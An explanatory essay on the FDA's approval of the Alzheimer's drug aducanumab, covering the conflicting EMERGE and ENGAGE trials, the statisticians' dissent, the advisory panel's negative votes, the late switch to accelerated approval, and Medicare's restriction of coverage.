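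Individual patients varied much more than that, so a physician could hardly have told from one patient whether the drug was working. Biogen had planned for a standard deviation of 1.92 points, which made the difference between the groups about a fifth of a standard deviation. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random patient on the high dose would have done better than a random patient on placebo about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a drug with no effect.

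The FDA's neurology reviewers thought the benefit was worth having. They argued that any change on this scale matters to patients, and that the drug had a larger effect, about 40 per cent, on a separate measure of daily activities.

The side effects were clearer. Brain scans showed swelling in 35 per cent of patients on the 10 mg dose, compared with 3 per cent on placebo. On that dose, the figure was 42 per cent among carriers of the gene variant and 20 per cent among non-carriers. Swelling, small bleeds or both appeared in 41 per cent of patients on the 10 mg dose, compared with 10 per cent on placebo. About a quarter of the affected patients on the 10 mg dose had symptoms, most often headache, and 0.3 per cent of all patients on that dose had serious symptoms.

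### Why did the trials disagree?

Biogen mainly attributed the difference between the trials to dose. Carriers in EMERGE were more likely than those in ENGAGE to have received at least 14 infusions at 10 mg. When Biogen and the FDA looked only at ENGAGE patients with long uninterrupted runs at that dose, the results were similar to those in EMERGE. Biogen also argued that, by chance, a few patients whose disease progressed unusually fast had ended up in ENGAGE's high-dose group and pulled down the average.

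The FDA's clinical reviewer, Kevin Krudys, accepted that ENGAGE was a negative trial but thought these analyses explained enough of its result that EMERGE remained "exceptionally persuasive". The agency's clinical pharmacology team ran simulations and concluded that a drug no better than placebo would almost never have produced the overall pattern of results.

Picking out patients who received many full doses undermines randomisation, which makes the groups alike at the start so that later differences come from the drug or from chance. Patients who got through 14 full doses had avoided severe swelling, kept attending and stayed well enough to continue. The FDA and Biogen matched them with similar placebo patients, but such matching can't account for traits that nobody recorded. The dose explanation also did not explain why ENGAGE patients with an intermediate number of full doses did worse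 than their counterparts in EMERGE.

Anyone who searches a failed trial for reasons it failed will usually find some. Biogen had much less reason to question whether EMERGE had succeeded by luck, but Tristan Massie, the FDA statistician who reviewed the application, searched the trial for signs that it had.

Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say* describes Massie's findings in detail. In EMERGE, the high-dose group declined at about the same rate before and after the protocol change, but the placebo group's average decline increased from 1.51 points among patients who enrolled before the change to 1.75 among those who enrolled after it. That 0.24-point difference is more than half the size of the supposed drug effect, and Massie suggested that a random worsening of the placebo group could explain the whole pattern. Non-carriers also posed a problem for the dose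 explanation, because they generally received more of the full doses but did no better than patients on placebo in EMERGE.

The apparent benefit was confined to carriers, who were also the most likely to have brain swelling. Swelling led to pauses in treatment and extra scans, so these patients and some of their physicians could guess that they were on the drug. The primary endpoint depends partly on what patients and relatives report, and people who believe the treatment is a promising drug may give more favorable reports. Biogen replied that the result held up when it left out scores recorded after an episode of swelling. Massie answered that leaving them out unbalances the groups, because swelling happened mostly to people on the drug. The trials barred treating physicians from discussing side effects with the raters, but the raters still had to rely on patients and relatives. It is hard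 to say who was right.

Massie and Krudys also disagreed about EMERGE's secondary endpoints, which were central to the case for the drug. The statistical plan set an order for the tests to limit the risk of a false positive. Massie read the plan as requiring the tests of the secondary endpoints to stop once the low dose had failed on the primary endpoint. If they continued, the chance of at least one false positive could be as high as 1 − 0.95² = 9.75 per cent. Krudys cited the company's figure of 9 per cent, half of which would be false positives in the drug's favour. Their figures were close, and they mostly disagreed about whether the plan allowed the tests to continue.

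Massie's explorations were also after the fact, and some of them may be wrong. Biogen said that the change in the placebo group had made little difference. The neurology reviewers pointed out that this group never declined by more than the 2 points the trial's designers had expected. But Biogen had to show that the drug worked, and Massie didn't have to prove that EMERGE was a fluke. Massie's basic objection rests on the analyses planned in advance, not on these explorations. Only the planned analyses deserved full weight, and they gave one success and one failure.

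How much is one success out of two worth? If the drug were useless, the chance of a result as favourable as EMERGE's would be half of 0.012, or 0.006, in any one trial. The chance of at least one such result in two trials would be

1 − (1 − 0.006)² ≈ 0.012, or about 1 in 84.

That is suggestive, but it is a long way from the 1 in 1,600 that two ordinary successes would provide. Another approach is to combine the trials. EMERGE's result was about 2.5 standard errors in the drug's favour and ENGAGE's was about 0.2 against it. For two trials of equal size, the combined result is (2.5 − 0.2) ÷ √2 ≈ 1.6 standard errors, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.10. By the usual standard, that is not significant. (Scott Emerson, a biostatistician on the panel, was harsher. Alzforum reports him as saying that two identical trials of a useless drug would have a 40 per cent chance of disagreeing this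 much, with an apparent benefit in one. It doesn't give his calculation, and the figure is far higher than the simple sums above would suggest.)

None of these sums allow for the early stop, which left almost half of the patients without a score at week 78.

### A year of joint work

By the time of the meeting, the FDA's neurology office was arguing much the same case as the sponsor, which the two had worked out together.

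In May 2019, two months after Biogen stopped the trials, its head of research, Alfred Sandrock, discussed the new findings with Billy Dunn, the FDA's senior neurology official, at a conference in Philadelphia. In June the agency and the company agreed to study the data together in a working group. Staff of the two House committees investigated the collaboration for 18 months. Their report, *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), counts at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between July 2019 and July 2020, or more than two a week, though the categories it lists add up to 118. The true number is unknown because Biogen kept the notes of the working meetings and the FDA did not consistently file them.

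The FDA is supposed to talk to sponsors, and it had a reasonable case for doing so here. Millions of people had the disease, no approved drug was known to slow it, and the evidence was unusually confusing. At the start, the agency listed five possible conclusions, among them that the drug was ineffective and that Biogen should run another trial. After complaints from Public Citizen (2020), which called the collaboration unprecedented, the FDA ordered an internal review. In 2021, the review found that the contacts were appropriate but "exceeded the norm in some respects".

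The loss of FDA statisticians from the group is more worrying. They took part at first. In September 2019 Massie told other statisticians at the agency that the data did not amount to substantial evidence, but the neurology team was not at that presentation. By October, nine months before Biogen finished submitting its application, the neurology team had told the company that the evidence pointed towards full approval on the strength of EMERGE. The statisticians said the neurology team stopped inviting them to the working group at about that time. They also recalled Dunn telling them in July 2020 that they should focus on EMERGE and did not have to review ENGAGE, but Massie reviewed both trials.

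As a result, the officials who presented the agency's case to the panel had spent a year working out with the sponsor why ENGAGE might not count. They could have believed their explanation in good faith, since people tend to believe explanations they have put that much work into, and the colleagues most likely to challenge them were no longer taking part in the discussions. According to the internal review, the neurology office did not realize how deeply the statisticians disagreed until about ten days before the panel's briefing materials were due.

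### The joint briefing document

The aducanumab panel received a single briefing document from the sponsor and the FDA, rather than separate ones that members could have compared. The FDA's cancer office had used joint documents nine times to avoid repetition, but its staff told the internal review that they would hesitate to use one when FDA reviewers disagreed. The neurology division had never used one before.

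The document had separate sections for Biogen's position and the FDA's, but the labels did not reliably show who had written each one. House committee staff found that the FDA had shown Biogen drafts of the agency's responses. On 9 October 2020, the FDA asked Biogen to move a paragraph that the FDA had written for its own section into Biogen's section. The final version includes the change, so panel members were given the FDA's paragraph as part of Biogen's position.

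Before the meeting, Fierce Biotech's *Data for Biogen's Alzheimer's hopeful aducanumab highly persuasive* reported that the FDA, in its part of the text, "agrees that the results of study 302 are highly persuasive". The statisticians first saw the joint text two or three days before their comments were due. Massie's review, which disagreed with the joint text, became the last appendix, starting on page 246 of a document of more than 300 pages. The table of contents listed it only as "Appendix 2". According to Dunn, the statisticians' managers insisted on including a separate review.

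The appendix drew attention from both the press and the panel. Pink Sheet's *Biogen's Aducanumab* reported the statisticians' call for a new trial alongside the agency's argument that one positive trial was enough. Panel members had also read the appendix. At the meeting, Dunn opened with a strong case for the drug and Krudys presented the clinical review, while Massie had only a recorded talk on the FDA's website. Yet members kept returning to Massie's points in their questions, and at least three thanked him by name at the end.

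The internal review concluded that a joint document "was not an appropriate approach in this instance". The document did not help the neurology office either, since several panel members came away thinking that the agency had taken the sponsor's side. This panel had an experienced biostatistician and several experts on drug evidence, but a panel with less statistical expertise might not have read as far as page 246.

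### Four questions and their tallies

Eleven members voted on four questions, choosing yes, no or uncertain on each. The question wording, slightly shortened here, comes from FDA's *Draft Questions* (2020). The tallies come from Oakes's *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab* (2020). Biogen's press release from the same day, *Update on FDA Advisory Committee's Meeting on Aducanumab in Alzheimer's Disease* (2020), gives the same figures for the first two questions.

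| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does EMERGE, viewed without regard for ENGAGE, provide strong evidence that supports the drug's effectiveness? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does PRIME, a small early trial, provide supportive evidence of effectiveness? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Has Biogen presented strong evidence that the drug affects the underlying disease process? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| In light of the exploratory analyses, PRIME and the effect on the disease process, is it reasonable to consider EMERGE as primary evidence of effectiveness? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

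Press reports of the vote can seem to contradict each other because they describe different questions. "Eight to one", the tally in Medical Xpress (2020), is the vote on EMERGE alone. "Ten to nothing" and "ten of 11" refer to the last question. NeurologyLive's *Aducanumab Approval Not Recommended by FDA Advisory Committee* reports both. The last vote better summarizes the panel's opinion because only that question let members consider all the evidence.

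The FDA asked the panel four questions, but not whether it should approve the drug. Alzforum's statement that the panel unanimously voted against approval is therefore a paraphrase, though it fairly reflects the panel's mood. Nobody on the panel was willing to treat EMERGE as the main proof that the drug worked, and nothing else in the application could serve as that proof.

The second question concerned PRIME (Study 103), a trial of 165 people that Biogen had designed mainly to test safety and find a dose. Patients on 10 mg had declined more slowly, and both Biogen and the FDA's clinical reviewer offered this as support for EMERGE. Massie noted that some participants had started standard Alzheimer's drugs during the trial. Excluding those participants raised the p-value from 0.04 to 0.1. Carriers of the gene variant had also done worse than non-carriers in PRIME, the opposite of what happened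 in EMERGE.

### How the questions steered the discussion

The FDA's question sheet began with a reminder that one large, consistent trial can sometimes count as substantial evidence. The next items covered EMERGE on its own, PRIME and the biological measurements. The failed trial came up for discussion only in the seventh of eight items, after three votes.

The first question was also hard to answer honestly. A member who thought that EMERGE looked positive in isolation, but that it made no sense to look at it in isolation, could truthfully vote yes and still give a misleading impression of their opinion. In the last question, the FDA asked members to vote "in light of the understanding provided by the exploratory analyses", when the main dispute was whether those analyses had provided any. This is hard to reconcile with the FDA's own guidance on leading questions and heavy qualification.

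Members objected openly, and one of the clearest objections came from Michael Gold, the AbbVie vice-president in the non-voting industry seat. He asked how anyone could "divorce the two studies from each other" when their designs were identical, although a loose standard of evidence would presumably have helped AbbVie as well as Biogen. Caleb Alexander, an expert on drug effectiveness at Johns Hopkins, said that the panel could not look at EMERGE in isolation. Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School said that PRIME could hardly support EMERGE when EMERGE itself was unconvincing. Emerson called the presentation "terrifically one-sided" and criticised the FDA for giving the same conclusions as the sponsor.

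The eight votes against EMERGE could mean that members refused to ignore ENGAGE, or that they found EMERGE weak even on its own. Their remarks suggest some of each. Madhav Thambisetty of the National Institute on Aging called the possible unblinding "a huge concern" and was among those who doubted that patients would notice such a small benefit. Joel Perlmutter, a neurologist at Washington University, said that approving a drug on weak data could delay good treatments, a reason that had little to do with either trial.

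Members also complained that presenters from the company and the FDA had "talked down the clock" instead of answering their questions. The exchange about the placebo group, perhaps the most important of the day, ended because time ran out.

Most of the panel's discussion pointed towards another trial, and Emerson suggested a quick design for one. Some participants had testified that they had been stable on the drug and declined when the infusions stopped. Emerson proposed giving everyone the drug, dropping those who did not seem to benefit, and then randomly switching some of the rest to placebo. If the people who switched got worse, the drug had been helping them. This design would test the patients' accounts without keeping anyone on placebo for long.

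Some specialists thought the panel was too harsh. Paul Aisen, an Alzheimer's researcher at the University of Southern California, told Alzforum that the discussion had been dismissive of important positive signals. That was a minority view among the 21 researchers Alzforum contacted, 18 of whom wanted more data before any approval. The 21 were not a random sample, but they had good reason to welcome a drug that worked.

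### What the panel said about amyloid

Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab* points out that the third question produced the most favorable result. Nobody voted no, but six members voted "uncertain", even though Oakes reports that members agreed in discussion that the drug clearly reduced amyloid. This was probably because the question covered the disease process as a whole. The FDA had also asked members to discuss tau and markers of nerve damage, and Biogen had tau measurements for only small groups of patients. A member who was sure about amyloid but unsure about the rest could reasonably vote "uncertain".

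The panel was therefore willing to say that aducanumab changed the brain. The FDA did not ask the panel whether removing amyloid was reasonably likely to help patients, although the agency's reviewers disagreed about this too. Massie found no compelling sign that individual patients who lost more amyloid declined less. The clinical pharmacology team replied that comparisons between individuals are misleading, because a trial randomises people to a dose, not to an amount of amyloid removed. The team preferred to compare whole groups, and found that greater removal went with slower decline across trials of seven amyloid antibodies. A panel of neurologists and statisticians would have been well suited to judge that argument.

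Accelerated approval depends on this point, and it had been one of the five options on the FDA's list in June 2019, nearly 17 months before the meeting. But the agency brought the application to the panel as a case for ordinary approval. Dunn (2021) later acknowledged in a memo to the panel's chair, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease*, that the meeting had not directly discussed accelerated approval. When the FDA turned to that pathway the following spring, the panel had answered whether the drug helped patients but not whether amyloid was a good enough substitute.

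## How the FDA approved the drug after the negative vote

When the panel met, the FDA was aiming to decide on aducanumab by December 2020, ahead of its formal deadline in March, but it missed that target. In January 2021, after Biogen sent further analyses, the agency extended the formal deadline by three months, to 7 June. Officials spent most of that time arguing over ordinary approval, the route the panel had considered. They then approved the drug by a different route, which they had settled on only in the last six weeks.

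### From the vote to the approval

The FDA's reviewers still disagreed after the vote. Krudys and the clinical pharmacology team recommended ordinary approval, and Massie recommended against approval. In the FDA's summary memo of 7 June 2021, Dunn and three colleagues acknowledged that the panel had largely endorsed Massie's analysis.

On 31 March and 7 April, the reviewers took their dispute to the Medical Policy and Program Review Council, a group of senior officials who advise on difficult drug decisions. The House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce later published the minutes.

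The clinical pharmacology team again presented its simulations, in which a useless drug almost never produced results like Biogen's. The statisticians replied that the team had decided what counted as "like Biogen's" after seeing the results. They also pointed out that each extra endpoint in the definition makes a match rarer, even if the drug did almost nothing on that endpoint. Suppose that a useless drug has a 0.6 per cent chance of matching EMERGE's result on the primary endpoint. If it must also come out ahead, by any margin at all, on a second and unrelated measure, the chance falls to

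0.006 × 0.5 = 0.003.

The evidence now looks twice as strong, although a useless drug comes out slightly ahead on the second measure half the time. (Real endpoints overlap, so the effect would be smaller.)

The council members agreed that EMERGE was positive and ENGAGE negative. One thought Biogen had supplied substantial evidence of a benefit to patients, but most did not, and most wanted a third trial. One member argued that approving a useless drug would be the worse mistake, because millions of people might take it and some would be harmed without any benefit. Another objected to counting PRIME as confirmatory evidence, since success in a small early trial is normally the reason to run a large one. The council members knew how the panel had voted, so their opinion was not fully independent, but these senior FDA officials had reached much the same conclusion as the outside advisers.

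One senior official raised accelerated approval, arguing that patients would accept some uncertainty and that the pathway had worked well for cancer drugs. According to the minutes, the council did not pursue this, "as this option had not been presented or otherwise discussed".

On 26 April, 19 days after the council's second meeting, the neuroscience office and the Office of New Drugs proposed accelerated approval to Patrizia Cavazzoni, the director of the FDA's drug centre. Cavazzoni supported it, along with the heads of the agency's biologics and cancer centres and the directors of clinical pharmacology and medical policy. The official who oversaw both the statisticians and the pharmacologists said she understood the arguments for and against. Sylva Collins, the head of biostatistics, dissented because she believed there was too little evidence for accelerated approval or any other kind.

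In a 23 June letter quoted by MDedge, Cavazzoni wrote that "every opinion was heard" and that scientific debate should be celebrated. The record supports the first claim, at least for people inside the agency. FDA officials told Biogen about the new pathway on 28 April and announced the approval on 7 June.

In Citeline's *Aduhelm's 'Complex' Circumstances Drove Extensive In-House Advice Process Before Accelerated Approval*, FDA officials describe accelerated approval as an option they considered in response to the panel's vote. They deny that it was a "default" and say that "it fit like a glove". But FDA leaders told House committee staff that the shift came only after the council's second meeting, five months after the panel's vote. House staff concluded that the agency had considered ordinary approval for nine months and then changed course in three weeks. Accelerated approval was already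 on the agency's list of options in June 2019, but the FDA examined it quickly.

### The case for accelerated approval

FDA leaders, including Peter Stein, who headed the Office of New Drugs, agreed with the panel that the trials alone did not convincingly show a benefit to patients (Dunn, Stein and Cavazzoni, 2021, *Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer Disease*). But they found the evidence strongly suggestive, and Congress had created accelerated approval for serious diseases where some doubt remains. The law requires a benefit to be "reasonably likely", and they stressed that this does not mean certain.

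Hardly anyone disputed that the drug removed plaque. It did so in all three trials, including the failed one, and higher doses removed more. To connect plaque with patients' symptoms, the officials cited inherited forms of the disease, the slower decline in most of the trial groups that lost more plaque, and similar findings for other amyloid antibodies. Small substudies also found lower levels of tau and a marker of nerve damage.

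This argument is persuasive largely because waiting could harm patients. People live four to eight years on average after a diagnosis of Alzheimer's dementia, and no approved drug was known to slow the disease. EMERGE and ENGAGE began in 2015 and were still running in 2019, so many people with early disease in 2021 would have been too ill to benefit by the time a new trial reported. Dunn and colleagues pointed out that, if the drug worked, the brain function patients lost in the meantime "would not be regained".

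If the drug didn't work, patients would have had infusions, scans and a risk of brain swelling that seldom caused serious symptoms. Biogen's required post-approval trial would eventually show the mistake, and Cavazzoni said in *FDA's Decision to Approve New Treatment for Alzheimer's Disease* that the agency could then take steps to remove the drug from the market. This leaves out some harms, including one Perlmutter had raised at the panel: approving a weak drug could delay better ones. But it is reasonable for a person with early Alzheimer's and few years of independence left to want to take the risk.

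In listening sessions with the FDA, many patients and relatives said they would accept some uncertainty in exchange for earlier access to aducanumab. BioCentury's *FDA cites patient, caregiver risk tolerance as factors in Alzheimer's approval* (2021) reports that these conversations influenced the decision. The Alzheimer's Association, the largest US charity for the disease, had also urged the agency to approve the drug.

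In May 2021, Aisen, the neurologist Jeffrey Cummings and four co-authors argued in a medical journal that aducanumab had produced a meaningful benefit. Several of them had worked on Biogen's trials or advised the company. Such ties are common among the leading researchers on any disease.

Patients' wishes are a good reason to tolerate more doubt about a drug, but the FDA had to rely on data to judge whether removing plaque helps.

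### How well does plaque predict benefit?

In February 2018, the FDA said in guidance for drug companies that there was "no sufficiently reliable evidence" that an effect on markers such as amyloid would be reasonably likely to predict a benefit. That guidance was still in force when the agency approved aducanumab.

Much of the evidence that Dunn and his colleagues listed in the summary memo for a link between plaque loss and slower decline came from the clinical results they had just called inadequate. They cited the slower decline in EMERGE and PRIME, the pattern across dose groups in Biogen's three trials, and early data from a follow-up study of EMERGE patients. In EMERGE, the high-dose group lost more plaque and declined more slowly than the placebo group, so the two would have appeared linked whatever the reason for the slower decline, including chance. If the agency doubted that EMERGE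 had shown a real benefit, it had to doubt the link for the same reason.

ENGAGE should have been a useful check on whether losing plaque helps patients. Its high-dose patients also lost a lot of plaque, yet they did about 2 per cent worse than patients on placebo. Dunn and his colleagues wrote that the relationship held in every group "except, as expected, for the high dose arm of Study 301" (ENGAGE). They could have expected this exception only because they already knew that the group had done badly. This is a fair example of the "logic jumps" that BioCentury's *FDA's rationale for amyloid surrogate endpoint sure to spark controversy* (2021) criticizes in the documents the agency released.

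Patients on the 10 mg dose in PRIME lost almost exactly as much plaque, relative to placebo, as the high-dose group in EMERGE (0.277 and 0.278 on the brain-scan measure of amyloid). If plaque loss predicts benefit, the two groups should have benefited about equally. But decline was 67 per cent slower than on placebo in PRIME and 22 per cent slower in EMERGE.

The difference between the PRIME and EMERGE results could be due to dosing or chance. Patients in PRIME got the full dose from the start, and only 23 people in the 10 mg group had a final score on the main scale. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the benefit in PRIME ran from 0.16 to 2.36 points, which includes EMERGE's 0.39. But a result that imprecise is little help in predicting how much benefit to expect from a given loss of plaque. The statisticians told the council that the relationship between plaque loss and benefit across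 trials depended heavily on PRIME, the smallest and shortest of the three.

The FDA also had data on individuals. Among 329 treated patients in EMERGE, the correlation between plaque loss and slower decline was 0.19, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it gives

0.19² ≈ 0.04,

so differences in plaque loss accounted for about 4 per cent of the differences in how patients ranked on decline. The true relationship may be stronger, because scores on the scale are noisy and noise pulls a correlation towards zero. The correlation was also stronger when the researchers used clinical scores from 28 weeks later, as one would expect if symptoms lag behind plaque. And the pharmacologists had a point that comparing individuals can mislead. Even so, 0.19 is not much of a reason to approve a drug.

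The best evidence came from other amyloid antibodies, because it did not depend on whether EMERGE was a fluke. In the pharmacologists' comparison, antibodies that removed little or no plaque had consistently failed to slow decline. The FDA told House committee staff that it had relied on results for lecanemab and donanemab as well as aducanumab. The panel could not have seen donanemab's mid-stage results, which the sponsor announced in January 2021 and published in March. These newer results are the strongest evidence that the agency did not simply reinterpret old data. However, the comparison across antibodies covers only a handful of drugs, tested in different patients by different methods.

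Later trials have supported the FDA's reliance on plaque removal more than its critics' objections to it. In September 2022, lecanemab, another amyloid antibody, slowed decline in a large trial. Two months later, a third, gantenerumab, failed in two trials, though it had removed less plaque than its maker expected. Citeline's *Aduhelm Shows Need For More FDA Transparency On Approval Decisions, Surrogate Endpoints* reports that the agency's leaders cited the lecanemab data when critics attacked the aducanumab decision at a meeting of the National Academies. Lecanemab's success makes it more plausible that removing plaque helps people with early disease. But it doesn't show that aducanumab helps them, and officials didn't have this evidence when they approved the drug in June 2021.

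Whether the evidence met the legal standard depends on the meaning of "reasonably likely", which Congress did not define with a number. The case was probably too weak in 2021 if the phrase means "more likely than not", but it was strong enough if the phrase means something like "a serious possibility with a good scientific rationale". The FDA has never had to say which it meant, and officials who wanted the drug approved had an incentive to choose the second reading.

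The original label was harder to defend. The FDA approved aducanumab for "the treatment of Alzheimer's disease", although Biogen had tested it only in people at an early stage. Officials told House committee staff that there was no reason to think the drug would bind to amyloid only in early disease. That is true, but binding was never in doubt. In the summary memo, Dunn and his colleagues had attributed the failure of earlier drugs partly to trials that included patients at later stages. That explanation is hard to reconcile with expecting aducanumab to help such patients. The agency narrowed the label a month after approval, at Biogen's request.

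### Did the agency answer the panel?

The panel had voted that EMERGE could not serve as the main proof that the drug helped patients, and the FDA ended up agreeing, so in one sense it did not override the panel. In a memo to the panel's chair, Nathan Fountain, Dunn presented accelerated approval as a way to deal with the uncertainty members had identified, and thanked them for their "invaluable" advice.

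This argument has some merit. Panel members and most of the internal council wanted another trial, and accelerated approval requires one. The disagreement was over whether Biogen should sell the drug before the result was known. That could take years, since the FDA gave the company until August 2029 to complete the trial. Citeline's *Aducanumab Accelerated Approval Reflects US FDA Flexibility* questions whether such a trial was feasible. Patients who can get a drug from their doctor have less reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo.

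However, the FDA bypassed the panel's objection about the surrogate. It had not asked members to vote on whether plaque predicts benefit, and Dunn had told them that the agency was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy". In a summary of the meeting that Dunn and his colleagues quoted in the memo, Krudys wrote that members mostly accepted the effect on plaque but "were skeptical" that it was related to changes in patients' symptoms. The FDA therefore knew that its advisers leaned towards no on the central question for accelerated approval.

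Dunn and his colleagues expected to be accused of rescuing a failed application. They agreed that companies often try to switch to a biological marker after a disappointing trial, and that the FDA should usually refuse. They argued that this case was different because amyloid is a defining feature of the disease and because there was clinical evidence of benefit. The first reason is good, but the second depends on the results of EMERGE.

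The FDA might have been able to consult the panel again before the deadline, which was six weeks after the briefing of 26 April. The law requires only 15 days' notice of a meeting, but screening members and preparing documents would have made the schedule very tight, and the agency might have needed another extension. A few months' delay would have mattered to patients if the drug worked, though when the agency approved it, it gave Biogen more than eight years to find out whether it did.

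### The internal review and the House investigation

At Cavazzoni's request, the Office of Medical Policy carried out an internal review of the neurology office's contacts with Biogen while officials were deciding on the drug. It interviewed six staff members and found the contacts appropriate. It finished its report on 30 May 2021, eight days before the approval.

The reviewers' criticisms of the joint briefing document show that they weren't simply protecting their colleagues. They also found that the dispute between the neurologists and the statisticians should have been taken to more senior officials. Under FDA policy, staff are supposed to take disagreements that lower levels can't resolve to the director of the drug centre, but the head of the Office of New Drugs first heard of this one at about the time the panel's documents were due. Staff on both sides of the dispute said it would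 have been very difficult to postpone the panel to seek agreement and still decide by December, though the agency ended up not deciding until June.

The review was not independent, though. The director of the Office of Medical Policy had supported accelerated approval at the briefing on 26 April, five weeks before her office finished its report on the conduct of the officials who had proposed that pathway. The review also covered events only through the panel meeting, so it did not address the change of pathway. The agency did not publish the report, which became public through the House investigation.

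House committee staff were harsher, calling the approval process "rife with irregularities". They also disputed one of the internal review's main justifications, that working closely with Biogen made sense because Dunn thought EMERGE might be "a home run". They pointed out that the agency had agreed to the joint work in June 2019, before anyone had done the analyses needed to support that judgement.

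They found that the FDA had not consulted any outside advisers or internal expert group about the change to accelerated approval. They accepted that the law did not require it to do so, but called the omission a "notable lapse", given what Dunn had told the panel about amyloid. The claim about internal groups is slightly too strong, since several senior experts attended the April briefing. But that meeting was held to approve or reject a proposal from the neuroscience office, and the council that normally debates such questions had not debated the change.

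### Three resignations

Three panel members resigned within days of the approval. Perlmutter, who had voted in November, left first. He objected that the FDA had ruled without further discussion with the panel.

Knopman had publicly opposed approval before the meeting but did not vote because he was recused. Explaining his resignation, he said he was disappointed by how the agency had treated the panel's advice and did not want to be in that position again.

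Kesselheim, who had voted, gave the longest explanation. In his letter to the acting commissioner, Janet Woodcock, he called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". He criticised the late switch to accelerated approval and disputed that the drug's effect on amyloid was likely to help patients. He had served on the panel when the FDA approved eteplirsen, a muscular dystrophy drug, after a negative vote in 2016. He concluded that the agency could not properly use the panel's scientific advice.

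Perlmutter and Knopman complained mainly about the process, and Kesselheim about both the process and the science. An agency that rejects advice can answer a complaint about the science by publishing its reasons, as the FDA did at length. It is harder to satisfy advisers who think officials asked them one question and then decided a different one.

The law allowed the FDA to approve aducanumab despite the negative vote. The vote made it awkward to defend the EMERGE trial as proof of benefit, and officials avoided this problem by using accelerated approval, which did not require that proof. Any decision-maker who receives non-binding advice can change the basis for a decision in the same way, sometimes for good reasons, since new evidence may arrive or the first question may have been wrong. The House committees recommended that the FDA keep better records of its meetings with sponsors, set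 rules for joint briefing documents and update its Alzheimer's guidance, but none of these changes would require the agency to return to a panel after changing the question. It would have been easier to ask the panel about accelerated approval in November 2020, when the people best placed to judge it were already in the meeting.

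## What the overridden vote still achieved

The FDA's approval allowed Biogen to sell aducanumab in the United States, but nobody had to prescribe it or pay for it. The company launched the drug in June 2021 under the name Aduhelm, at $56,000 a year. By September, only about 100 people had received it. Biogen needed about 10,000 patients by the end of the year to meet investors' expectations.

### Hospitals, private insurers and Europe

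The Cleveland Clinic and Mount Sinai, two large hospital systems, announced in July 2021 that they would not give patients aducanumab. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs its own hospitals, left it off its standard drug list. Some private insurers had also signalled reluctance to cover it before Medicare made its own coverage decision, according to *CMS Aduhelm Decision*, an analysis by the law and consulting firm Manatt.

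In December 2021 Biogen halved the price to $28,200. The cut partly addressed complaints about cost, but it gave doctors who doubted that the drug worked no new reason to prescribe it. That same month the European Medicines Agency's expert committee recommended refusing the drug, and Biogen withdrew its European application the following April.

### Medicare pays only inside trials

Most Americans with Alzheimer's disease are over 65 and have Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. If 500,000 of them had taken aducanumab at its original price, the bill would have been

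500,000 × $56,000 = $28 billion a year.

In 2019 Medicare spent $37 billion on all the drugs that doctors administer.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, can pay only for treatments that are "reasonable and necessary" for its patients, a separate legal test from the FDA's. CMS opened a review of aducanumab and similar antibodies five weeks after the approval. Its *National Coverage Analysis (NCA) Proposed Decision Memo*, dated 11 January 2022, describes a search that found more than 250 relevant papers. CMS staff concluded that none of the 12 large trials of these antibodies had "confidently demonstrated a clinically meaningful improvement". They proposed to pay for the drugs only in randomised trials that CMS approved or the National Institutes of Health supported.

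The Alzheimer's Disease Policy Task Force (2022), a coalition of patient groups, objected that this amounted to refusing coverage, and that it was unethical to make patients risk receiving a placebo when an approved treatment existed. That is a serious objection if the FDA was right that the drug would probably help, but CMS was not convinced of this. *Medicare Coverage of Monoclonal Antibody Treatments for Alzheimer’s Disease* (Arad, Bhuiyan Khan and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that CMS had not specified how large a benefit would be enough, or whether trials already under way could supply the proof. CMS was also restricting a whole class of drugs on evidence that came mostly from aducanumab and older antibodies.

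CMS received more than 10,000 comments and softened the rule for later drugs. Under the final version, which CMS (2022) announced on 7 April, coverage depends on how the FDA approved the drug. If the FDA relied on a surrogate such as plaque, Medicare pays only for patients in a randomised trial. If it relied on a direct measure of benefit, Medicare pays for patients in a much wider range of studies, including registries that collect data from routine care.

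Aducanumab fell under the stricter rule. Biogen said the decision "effectively denies all Medicare beneficiaries access", according to DCAT's *CMS Finalizes Medicare Coverage for Certain mAbs for Alzheimer’s Disease*. BioCentury's *CMS decision kills Aduhelm prospects, opens door to next amyloid mAbs* gave much the same forecast for the drug but saw an opportunity for its successors. The rule also gave other companies a reason to prove a benefit to patients before applying for approval. Alzforum reported that Roche, then still testing gantenerumab, would seek ordinary approval. In February 2023 CMS rejected a request from the Alzheimer's Association to reconsider.

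### How much did the vote cause?

European regulators assessed the same two conflicting trials and had no obligation to consider an American panel's opinion. Their refusal to approve aducanumab suggests that the data alone could have been enough to reject it.

The vote plays a supporting role in Medicare's documents. In the January memo, CMS staff record it as "10 against approval, 0 for approval, 1 abstention". That is slightly wrong, because the panel never voted on approval and the eleventh member chose "uncertain". The staff also quote an article by Caleb Alexander, a voting member of the panel, and cite Knopman among the experts who had questioned Biogen's analysis. They repeat Massie's suggestion to the panel that EMERGE's result may have been positive because the placebo group worsened by chance. Arad and colleagues write that CMS "highlighted" the panel's findings. AMCP's *Summary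 Proposed Decision Memo* (2022), prepared for people who manage drug benefits, lists the vote alongside the published criticism.

But the memo's conclusion would stand without any of this. CMS staff reasoned that two trials had conflicted and that Biogen's later analysis did not resolve the conflict. CMS did not mention the panel when it announced the final decision. Medicare would probably have restricted the drug without the vote. But the vote made it easier for CMS to defend declining to pay for an FDA-approved drug, because it could point out that the FDA's own advisers had not been persuaded either.

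CMS did not convene its own advisory committee for coverage decisions. The memo gives no reason, but the FDA's panel had already done much of that committee's work in public.

The meeting may have mattered more than the vote. When CMS wrote its memo, Biogen had not published the two trials in a peer-reviewed journal, but the panel's briefing document, which included Massie's dissent, had been public since November 2020. If the FDA had approved the drug without a meeting, outsiders would have seen the agency's reviews only after the approval, and hospitals and insurers would have had much less time to form a view.

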